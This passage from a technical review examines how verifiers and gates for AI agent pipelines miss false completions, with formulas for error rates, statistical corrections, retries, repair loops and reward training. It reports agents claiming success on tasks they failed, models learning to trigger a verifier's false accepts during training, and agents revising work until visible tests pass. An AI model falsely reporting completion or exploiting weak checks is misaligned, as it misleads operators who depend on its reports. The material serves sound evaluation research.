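Items can also be missing because of how the gate searches for them. One gate was supposed to detect invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it couldn't match a citation to any report outside the list. It passed a document containing an invented citation because it found no citations to examine.

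Yin and colleagues found similar faults in established benchmarks. They excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the official verifier counted skipped tests as passes. In another task, the verifier checked for an unwanted browser alert and passed the work if the browser failed to start. On some SWE-bench tasks, an empty test report received full marks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also searched their own test suite and found 14 vacuous tests among 2,811. Three were security tests that still passed after the researchers removed the tools those tests were meant to inspect. One of the 14 was hours old, and its author had spent that day fixing the same fault elsewhere.

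To prevent this, a gate should first require that the expected items exist, as the repaired account-book gate does, and that they have content. Requiring too many items causes false rejects, so the tester has to measure β again after the repair.

### Checks whose answer comes from the work itself

A check can also fail when all the work is present, because the value it tests comes from the subject it judges. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation. In their notation, a check on a subject s applies a criterion Q to a value f(s). If s can set f(s) regardless of the facts, even a strict Q provides no assurance.

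They found three cases in the software around their gates. One rule required every passing verdict to include a reason, but it relied on the verdict's own code to report whether the reason was empty. An installation test used a stand-in for the operating system that always reported success, although many real systems would have refused the installation. The log recorded which gate had made a decision by reading a label that the gate itself could set.

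Neither set of seeded faults could have exposed these defects, because the faults change the agent's files and the defects are in the software that reads those files. Two commercial AI agents found the defects while auditing code they hadn't written, and the researchers reproduced each finding by hand. The audit had no set of known defects to compare against, so it can't show how many the agents missed.

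A verifier that only compares an agent's outputs with each other may accept a run in which the outputs are all present and agree but are all wrong. To catch such errors, the verifier needs a value from a source the agent can't control. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) applies this idea to agents that work across several computer applications. The benchmark's developers tie each verifier to values from a known correct run, then plant errors to see whether it catches them.

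## From verifier error to the reported completion rate

Once testers have measured α and β, they can calculate how far a pipeline's reported completion rate is from the true one. The verifier passes a share 1 − β of the tasks that are really done, which make up θ of the total. It also passes a share α of the tasks that aren't done, which make up the remaining 1 − θ. The reported completion rate is the sum:

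p = θ(1 − β) + (1 − θ)α.

The term (1 − θ)α is the share of all tasks that become false completions. Dividing it by p gives the share of accepted work that is wrong:

(1 − θ)α / p.

The table applies both formulas to one verifier, with an α of 10% and a β of 5%.

| Tasks | True rate θ | Reported rate p | Wrong and accepted, share of all tasks | Wrong share of accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
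| Easy | 80% | 78% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Medium | 66.7% | 66.7% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Hard | 30% | 35.5% | 7% | 19.7% |
| Impossible | 0% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but about one in 40 "done" marks is wrong on easy tasks and one in five on hard ones. An operator who measures the share of wrong marks on easy tasks can't assume it will hold for hard ones.

Whether p is too high or too low depends on how often the agent succeeds. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that p overstates θ when θ is below α/(α + β) and understates it above that point. For the verifier in the table, the reported rate is exactly right when θ is two thirds, because wrong work that passes and correct work that fails cancel out. One in 20 accepted tasks is still wrong, so an accurate completion rate is not evidence that a pipeline has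 no false completions.

A reported completion rate can be too low and still include false completions. Three people labelled 100 runs for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, and considered 44 successful. A model judge passed 32 of these and two of the 56 failures, so it reported a completion rate of 34%, ten points too low. With the same error rates, the judge would overstate the completion rate of any agent that completes fewer than about 12% of its tasks.

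Other verifiers overstate success at most true completion rates. In *TeamBench* (2026), where agents with separate roles work together, the verifier agents passed 49.4% of wrong work and rejected 6.6% of correct work in 1,083 runs. Verifiers with these error rates overstate the success of any team that completes less than 88% of its tasks. If a team completed half its tasks, they would report a 71% completion rate, and about a third of the work they accepted would be wrong.

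An agent's success rate can affect the share of its accepted claims that are false even more than a large difference in α does. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks, and its counts show the effect of accepting every completion claim. The stronger agent, Qwen3.7 Plus, completed 290 tasks and claimed to have completed 331, with 64 false claims. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113 and claimed 214, with 118 false claims. The stronger agent claimed success on 90% of its failures and the weaker one on 48%. Yet 19% of the stronger agent's claims were false, compared with 55% of the weaker one's, because the stronger agent failed much less often.

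### Errors over a chain of steps

Many pipelines divide a task into steps and put a gate after each one. If θ is now the share of steps that the agent gets right, a step lets an error through with probability (1 − θ)α. Over k independent steps, the chance that at least one error gets through is

1 − (1 − (1 − θ)α)^k.

If 20% of steps go wrong and α is 5%, the gate lets an error through at each step 1% of the time. Over twenty steps, it lets at least one through about 18% of the time. This assumes someone correctly repairs every step the gate rejects. Automatic retries would instead give wrong work more chances to pass.

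It also assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. An agent that misreads the goal may get several steps wrong in the same way, and the gate may miss all of them for the same reason. Errors then cluster in fewer runs, so the chance that a run contains at least one is lower. If all twenty errors always occurred together, they would affect only 1% of runs. However the errors are related, the chance can't exceed 20%, the sum of the twenty separate chances.

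Long chains therefore need gates that very rarely accept wrong outputs. To keep the chance of an undetected error to 1% over these twenty steps, α would have to be about 0.25%. To support that figure at 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the gate on about 1,200 wrong outputs and see it reject every one.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for p can also be written as p = α + θ(1 − α − β). Solving for θ gives

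θ = (p − α) / (1 − α − β).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the hard tasks in the table, it converts the reported 35.5% to (35.5 − 10)/85, or 30%. The operator can then use this θ to estimate how much of the accepted work is wrong, but the correction can't identify which accepted tasks are wrong.

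Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes wrong work as often as correct work. Yin and colleagues use the same quantity, averaged over tasks, as their main score for verifiers. J also determines how much of a real improvement appears in the reported rate. If an agent's true completion rate rises by 10 points, the reported rate rises 8.5 points with the verifier in the table but only 4.4 points with the verifiers in *TeamBench*.

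When J is 0, the reported rate contains no information about the true rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found such a gate on a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Because the gate rejected nothing, α is 100%, β is 0%, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

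The gate was designed to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A model judge also read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220. But the gate didn't use the judge's notes, and it passed all 220. No formula can recover the true completion rate from the results of a gate that never rejects anything.

The correction also assumes that the verifier does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the verifier passes wrong work more often than correct work, J is negative and p rises as θ falls. An operator who sees a negative J should repair the verifier before applying the correction.

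### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

Testers estimate α and β from a limited number of labelled outputs, called a calibration set, so the corrected rate is uncertain even if the verifier has judged a million tasks. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + θ²β(1 − β)/m₁] / (1 − α − β).

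Here n is the number of tasks used to compute the reported rate, m₀ is the number of wrong outputs used to measure α, and m₁ is the number of correct outputs used to measure β. Increasing the number of tasks shrinks only the term with n.

For the hard tasks, with 10,000 judged and α and β each measured on 100 outputs, the 95% interval for θ is 30% plus or minus 5.2 points. Treating α and β as exactly known would give plus or minus 1.1 points, which is far too narrow. Judging infinitely many tasks would reduce the margin only from 5.2 to 5.1 points, so further money should go toward labeling more outputs to measure α and β.

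One of the adjustments prevents a measured α of zero from counting as exact. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each group of labelled outputs before they calculate the interval, so zero errors in 100 counts as one in 102.

In simulations with an α of 30% and a β of 10%, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around p almost never did, except for a few values of θ.

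They also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between correct and wrong outputs to get the shortest interval. For the verifier in the table, their rule would assign about 72% of the labels to wrong outputs if the tasks are hard and about 28% if they are easy. However, the rule is designed to estimate θ, not α.

The standard error has J in its denominator, so a weak verifier greatly magnifies any mistake in α or β. Too few labels can produce an impossible corrected rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For the film data, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

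Researchers often replace such results with the nearest possible value. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model judge to find similar comments by different reviewers, sets negative estimates to zero. It also randomly varies the judge's error rates within their sampling uncertainty so that the final interval reflects it.

For completion rates, this practice can produce a false 100%. Suppose an agent really completes 98% of its tasks, α is 10% and β is 2%, but the tester has estimated β at 5%. The reported rate is 96.2%, and the correction gives 101.5%. Cutting that to 100% would suggest that the agent completed every task. An estimate outside the possible range means that the error rates are too uncertain or no longer apply, and a report should state the estimate before it is cut.

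### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. People label a random sample of the pipeline's outputs, and the analyst subtracts the share they judge correct from the verifier's pass rate on that sample. Subtracting this difference from p gives the estimate of θ.

For example, people label 200 of the 10,000 hard tasks and find that the verifier passed 14 wrong outputs and rejected 3 correct ones. The verifier's pass rate in the sample is therefore too high by 11 in 200, or 5.5 points. Subtracting 5.5 from 35.5 gives 30%.

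A refinement called PPI++ starts from the share of the sample that people found correct, then adjusts it for any difference between the verifier's pass rates in the full set and in the sample. It gives the adjustment less weight when the verifier is less informative, so with a useless verifier the estimate is the share from human review alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas to 10,000 tasks with a θ of 30% and 200 random labels.

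| Method | 95% interval, α 10% and β 5% | 95% interval, α and β both 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.7 points | ±34 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.1 points | ±8.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.8 points | ±6.2 points |

With the good verifier, every method improves on using the human labels alone. With the weak one, the Rogan–Gladen correction is almost useless, and even PPI++ gains very little from 10,000 extra verdicts. Chen and colleagues simulated similarly weak judges and found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

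The same problem appeared with real preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and people's choices for 10% of the comparisons served as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

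Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited verdicts. If α and β are equal, both have to be below about 15%, and even then the correction helps only when θ is close enough to 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help.

The adjustment in prediction-powered inference depends on how often the agent succeeds. Applying the hard tasks' 5.5-point adjustment to the easy tasks would lower the reported 78% to 72.5%, when the true rate is 80%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 80% if α and β haven't changed. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it when the calibration set and the new tasks contain different shares of correct work.

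### Using one agent's error rates for another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a verifier's error rates once and using them for every later agent can reverse a comparison between two models. Reusing the rates is tempting because it saves a lot of labelling.

In the test, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true accuracy. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison.

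In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model by 4.8 points. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma minus Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
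| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The uncorrected verdicts already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The interval from the shared correction lies entirely on the wrong side of zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the conclusion. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and the resulting interval excludes the true difference.

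The cause was a large difference in β. The judge rejected 25.4% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1.2% of Qwen's. Its α was similar for both models, at 65.2% and 60.5%. If an analyst uses borrowed rates α′ and β′ in place of the correct α and β, the resulting error in θ is

[(1 − θ)(α − α′) − θ(β − β′)] / (1 − α′ − β′).

For Gemma, this comes to about −46 points, most of the 52 points by which the estimate was too low. The judge's J for Qwen was only 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied the mismatch by 2.6.

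Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its interval. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning because the interval excluded zero. In maths, the interval included zero, so the check would not have given a clear warning, even though the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6) when the two models were almost equally accurate.

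A comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the models' accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, more than twice the true values of 33.4% and 30.8%. The two errors were almost equal, so the estimated difference of 2.5 points was close to the true difference of 2.6.

These are exam answers rather than agents' work, but Li found that judges pass more of a capable agent's failing patches, which suggests the same danger. A new version of an agent needs at least a small calibration set of its own.

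### A verifier for retail and airline agents

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports counts for a verifier on customer-service tasks from tau2-bench. After each conversation, the model that had acted as the agent checked the result by reading at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters. It could reject the result but had no access to the database. The benchmark's own check served as the reference. Six models produced 229 retail episodes with this verifier, and 92 were correct.

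| Retail episodes | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejected | 16 | 83 |
| Not rejected, agent claimed completion | 76 | 48 |
| Not rejected, no claim | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 137 |

An episode counts as accepted only if the agent claimed completion and the verifier didn't reject it. The researchers treat a normal end to the conversation as a claim. Their figures for each model imply 223 claims, and all six episodes without a claim were wrong. The verifier accepted 76 correct episodes and 48 wrong ones.

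Without the verifier, 131 of the same episodes would have been false completions, or 57.21% of all episodes. With it, there were 48, or 20.96%. The improvement is smaller for anyone relying on a "done" mark, because the share of accepted episodes that were false completions fell from 131 of 223 (59%) to 48 of 124 (39%).

The two shares can also rank models in opposite orders. GLM-4 Flash had fewer false completions than DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 12 in 48 episodes compared with 14 in 48. But GLM-4 Flash completed only four tasks correctly, so at least 75% of its accepted episodes were wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 30 correctly, and between 32% and 50% of its accepted episodes were wrong.

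In a smaller test on airline tasks, the verifier rejected 25 of 41 wrong episodes, the same 61% as in retail. But it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, or 41%, compared with 17% in retail. Part of this difference may be chance, since so few airline episodes were correct.

The airline episodes are another example of using borrowed error rates. The verifier did not reject 26 of the 58 episodes (45%). Correcting this figure with the retail error rates gives an estimated true completion rate of 12.5%, but the benchmark's check found 29%. The verifier's error rate on wrong work was nearly the same as in retail, so almost all of the error in the estimate comes from the change in β.

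### When a verifier is worth its cost

Zhang, Xu and Chen also provide a formula for deciding whether a change to a pipeline is worth making. Its net value per task is

V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC,

where V is the value of a correct completion and L is the loss from a false one. ΔP is the increase in the true completion rate, ΔF is the reduction in false completions as a share of all tasks, and ΔC is the added cost per task.

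On retail tasks that change an order or account, pipelines with the verifier had a false completion rate 48.38 points lower than a basic pipeline, averaged over the six models. The added cost was $0.0079 per task. The true completion rate was also 6.55 points higher, but the verifier can't have caused this gain because it acts only after the agent has finished. With ΔP set to zero, the verifier pays for itself if L, the cost of a false completion, is more than $0.0079/0.4838, or about 1.6 cents. Its net value per task is $0.96 if a false completion costs $2, and $96.75 if it costs $200.

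An operator could instead spend the money improving the agent. When the researchers gave agents a written plan for each task, the true completion rate on these tasks rose by 19 points and false completions fell by 17. If a correct completion is worth $8.67, the average of the three values they tried, the plans are worth more than the verifier only if a false completion costs less than about $5. This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the plans.

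The threshold of 1.6 cents is so low partly because the formula leaves out the cost of rejecting correct work, an omission the researchers acknowledge. If withholding a correct completion costs W, the retail verifier avoids 83 losses of L but causes 16 losses of W. Ignoring the small running cost, it is worth using if L exceeds about 0.19W. For the airline tasks, the verifier avoids 25 losses of L and causes seven of W, so the threshold is 0.28W.

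If people review every rejection instead, they have to look at 99 retail episodes to prevent 83 false completions. At $3 per review, a false completion has to cost at least $3.60 to justify the verifier. The verifier also acts after the agent has changed the database, so some of the harm may remain. For example, rejecting an episode doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already issued.

For any verifier, the condition with withheld work included is

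(1 − θ)(1 − α)L > θβW + ΔC.

The left side is the loss that the verifier prevents, and it shrinks as the agent improves. For the verifier with an α of 10% and a β of 5%, ignoring ΔC, L has to be at least 0.02W on hard tasks, where the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and at least 0.22W on easy tasks, where it succeeds 80% of the time. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time, L has to be at least 5.5W, because the verifier then rejects more than five correct completions for every wrong one it catches.

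## Retrying, selecting and training against a verifier

Many pipelines have the agent try again after a rejection. This completes more tasks, but it also gives wrong work more chances to pass. Suppose an agent gets a task right on 20% of its attempts, and the verifier's α and β are both 5%. Each attempt ends in a correct acceptance 19% of the time (20% × 95%), a false completion 4% of the time (80% × 5%), and a rejection the other 77% of the time.

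If the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts, the pipeline eventually records every task as done. The ratio of correct to false acceptances stays at 19 to 4, so 4/23 of all tasks, or 17.4%, become false completions. The share of accepted work that is wrong was the same after one attempt, but retrying produces more than four times as many false completions because tasks that would have stalled are now accepted.

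That calculation assumes every task is equally hard. On a task the agent can't do, any acceptance is false. The verifier rejects all twenty independent wrong attempts with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so it accepts at least one of them 64% of the time.

Results from single attempts don't show how many such tasks a workload contains. The table compares two workloads on which the agent's average single-attempt success rate is 20%. On the uniform workload, the agent has a 20% chance of success on every task. On the mixed one, it has an 80% chance on a quarter of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

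| Attempts allowed | Uniform: correct | Uniform: false completion | Mixed: correct | Mixed: false completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 60.2% | 12.7% | 24.7% | 17.3% |
| 20 | 82.2% | 17.3% | 24.7% | 48.4% |
| No limit | 82.6% | 17.4% | 24.7% | 75.3% |

On the mixed workload, five attempts complete almost everything the agent can do, and nearly every later acceptance is false. Real workloads tend to be mixed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

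Attempts at the same task may not be independent either. An agent may repeat a wrong answer, and a test suite will normally return the same verdict each time. If all twenty attempts were identical, the chance of a false acceptance would be 5% instead of 64%. Feedback can raise or lower the chance, because an agent that learns why the verifier rejected its work may correct the fault or may change only the part that the verifier checks.

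### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* that retrying has a ceiling. They studied HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems, using the original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the reference check. For each model, they used at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

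For a single task, the ceiling follows from a formula that Iyengar proves for independent attempts. If θ and p are the true and reported completion rates of one attempt, the chance of ending with a correct acceptance within N attempts is

[θ(1 − β)/p] × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but retries cannot raise the first, which is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. That share is 82.6% in the opening example, so a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt would do better than this agent, even if the agent had unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues found many such cases. Some weaker models were right less often, even among solutions that passed the original tests, than GPT-4o was on a single attempt.

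They also asked how many attempts an operator should allow. A correct solution earned one point, a wrong solution that passed the verifier lost points, and a task with no passing solution scored zero. The score ignored computing time. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

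The best limit is low because the easy tasks pass early and leave the hard ones behind. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It classes 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests have an α of 25% and a β of zero. These values give the following chances for each attempt, provided the tests rejected all the earlier ones:

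| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a false acceptance is more likely than a correct one. If a false completion does as much harm as a correct one does good, the operator should stop after two attempts.

The ceiling argument applies to any verifier that sometimes passes wrong work, but the limits depend on the model and the tests. For Code Llama, false acceptances became more common only gradually, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would raise the ceiling.

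### Stronger agents and a higher α

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar analysed their released solutions and found that stronger models' wrong outputs pass the same tests more often. On HumanEval, this rate, α, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy across 17 models was 0.97. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although the two findings seem to conflict.

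The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass. The table combines Iyengar's two values of α with assumed success rates of 10% and 85%, and sets β to zero, as in the simple model above.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
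| Attempts that are correct (assumed) | 10% | 85% |
| Wrong attempts that pass (α) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong and accepted, share of all attempts | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Wrong share of accepted attempts | 12% | 5% |

The stronger model's α is about twenty times the weaker model's, but its accepted work is wrong less than half as often, as with the two agents in *CURA*. An operator who upgrades the agent but keeps using the old α of 1.5% would expect about 0.3% of the new agent's accepted work to be wrong, when the true figure is 5%.

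A likely reason for the higher α is that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models judge answers written by 15 models. Weak models' wrong answers often contained surface errors such as self-contradictions, which made them easy to reject. Strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the judges passed more of their wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a model-based verifier whose α rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged became stronger. Li's study of coding agents, described earlier, found the same tendency in judges of patches.

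If the verifier gives a score, the operator can correct for some of this by adjusting the pass threshold, which isn't possible with a test suite that only reports pass or fail. Iyengar compared two Llama models' answers to maths problems using 19 scoring models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than the weaker model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did.

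### Choosing among several attempts

A pipeline can collect several attempts and submit the one with the highest score, instead of accepting the first that passes. Its accuracy is then limited by how often the top-scoring answers are correct. In Iyengar's data, choosing by a score that combines several verifiers gave a correct answer on 86–93% of problems in MATH-500, compared with about 81% when model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, choosing by the combined score gave a correct answer on only about 43%, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge's verdict. Good results from a scoring method on one kind of task are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

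How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. In Iyengar's data, one coding agent solved 32.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt and no filter. Rejecting patches that a model-based verifier scored below 0.5 reduced the solve rate to 25.1%, because the filter discarded some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar counts a stall as a failure, so this comparison doesn't reflect the benefit of preventing false completions. Under the same measure, stricter thresholds became worthwhile from about four attempts, when another correct patch could replace a discarded one.

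### Repair loops in which both sides make mistakes

After a rejection, some pipelines have a model revise the existing work instead of starting again. This repairer may fix wrong work, but it may also damage correct work that the verifier wrongly rejected. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model both possibilities. Let r be the probability that a repair makes wrong work correct, and d the probability that it makes correct work wrong. (The paper calls these α and β, which have other meanings here.) If an output has a probability b of being correct, one more repair changes that probability by

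(1 − b)r − bd.

This is positive only while b is below r/(r + d), so the pipeline should stop repairing once b reaches that value.

The stopping point can vary widely. Wu and colleagues measured r and d for the model Qwen2.5-3B on school-level maths problems. In an ordinary loop, r was 42% and d was 2%, so repair was worthwhile for answers less than 95% likely to be correct. When they changed a number or condition in the repairer's copy of the problem as a stress test, r fell to 32% and d rose to 79%, which lowered the threshold to 29%. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would therefore be worth repairing in the ordinary loop but not in the stress test.

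A pipeline can't observe b directly, so Wu and colleagues' method, VRR-Stop, estimates it from eight verifier verdicts in each round, allowing for the verifier's error rates. The method estimates r and d from up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs before and after repair. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct in three settings.

| Rule | Qwen, ordinary loop | Qwen, altered problem | Llama-3-8B, altered problem |
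|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74.0% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Five repairs, whatever the verdicts | 87.5% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| VRR-Stop | 84.5% | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| VRR-Guard | 81.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |

The fall from 70.0% to 11.6% comes from repairing every answer five times, even when the verifier has accepted it. An ordinary gate, which stopped as soon as most of the eight verdicts were favourable, got 69.0% right, only 3.2 points below VRR-Stop. VRR-Stop's 2.2-point lead over no repair could be due to chance. If r and d were constant, as the model assumes, repeated repair would have levelled off at 29% correct, so at least one of these rates must have changed in later rounds.

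Reported acceptance can rise while the share of correct work falls. In a loop that stops at the first acceptance, the number of tasks recorded as done never falls from one round to the next, even if the repairer damages the remaining work. The acceptance rate of the current versions can also rise if repairs make wrong work look more convincing, which raises α. Suppose β is 10%, the share of correct work falls from 70% to 60%, and α rises from 20% to 50%. Acceptance then rises from 69% to 74%. If α and β stayed constant and the verifier did better than chance, acceptance would fall along with the share of correct work.

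For example, one problem in the stress test involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The agent's first answer, 75 dollars, was correct, but only four of the eight verdicts were favourable, so it went to the repairer, whose altered copy of the problem said 17 minutes instead of 10. The repairer changed the answer to 40 dollars, and six of eight verdicts on that answer were favourable. Across the stress test, repairs made a correct answer wrong on 55% of the problems, and most verdicts were favourable for 24% of these repairs.

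VRR-Stop failed with Llama because the verifier accepted wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. It estimated β at about 8% when the actual value was 61%, so it treated rejections of correct answers as strong evidence of errors and kept repairing. VRR-Guard, a simpler rule for such cases, keeps the current version unless a new one gets at least five more favourable verdicts out of eight. In all seven settings, VRR-Guard scored at most two points below making no repairs, but it gained less than repeated repair when the repairer was good.

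These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and several gave the repairer false information by design, so they don't show how often current agents damage correct work. But repeated repair was unsafe even with a good verifier. On MATH-500, with an α of 11% and a β of 12%, five unconditional repairs reduced the share of correct answers from 80% to 15%. Operators should keep earlier versions and measure r and d for their own repairer before allowing many rounds of repair.

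### Training on a verifier's verdicts

Training on a verifier's verdicts changes how the model behaves on all later tasks, while a retry affects only the task being retried. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that the kind of verifier error usually matters more than the error rate.

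Random errors mostly slow learning. On average, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one by J = 1 − α − β, which also appears in the Rogan–Gladen correction. Learning slows as J shrinks and stops when J is zero. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than correct ones. False accepts seem to do more damage than false rejects. In one set of coding experiments with J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.

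Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on MBPP while deliberately corrupting its test results. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result in a group of answers to the same problem. Training compares answers within a group, so a reversal pushes the model in the opposite direction. If 20% of groups are reversed, 60% of the useful signal remains on average (80% − 20%).

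With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's score stayed within one point of the 89% it reached with clean results. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The 95% interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points, so the true loss there could be more than one point.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, so there was no lasting blind spot for the model to learn to exploit. They also replaced the tests with model judges, whose mistakes are less random. The best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90% with the real tests. Each judge result comes from a single training run.

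The most harmful errors are false accepts that the model can learn to trigger. In a controlled experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier passed any answer with a particular feature, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under normal training. This can happen even when α is low at first, because training makes whatever earns a reward more common. An α measured before training may therefore be far below the α after training.

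Errors that the model can't trigger may do little harm to its ability but still distort the reported results. In another study from the review, incomplete unit tests raised the training score by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate tests changed by only 0.20, so the training score overstated the model's progress.

Developers can also reduce the effect of false rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker as the main source of rewards and has a small language model review rejected answers. The method estimates β from these reviews and uses it to correct the training signal. Gupta and Joshi point out that no study has tested such corrections against false accepts that the model can learn to trigger.

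They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trusted check alongside the reward. They found no study that trained a model on verdicts about agents' work. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

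An agent can also fit its work too closely to a verifier without any training, by revising the work until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run a visible set of tests that mostly check one feature at a time. A held-out set checks whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The task description requires such combinations, and a reference solution for each task passes both sets.

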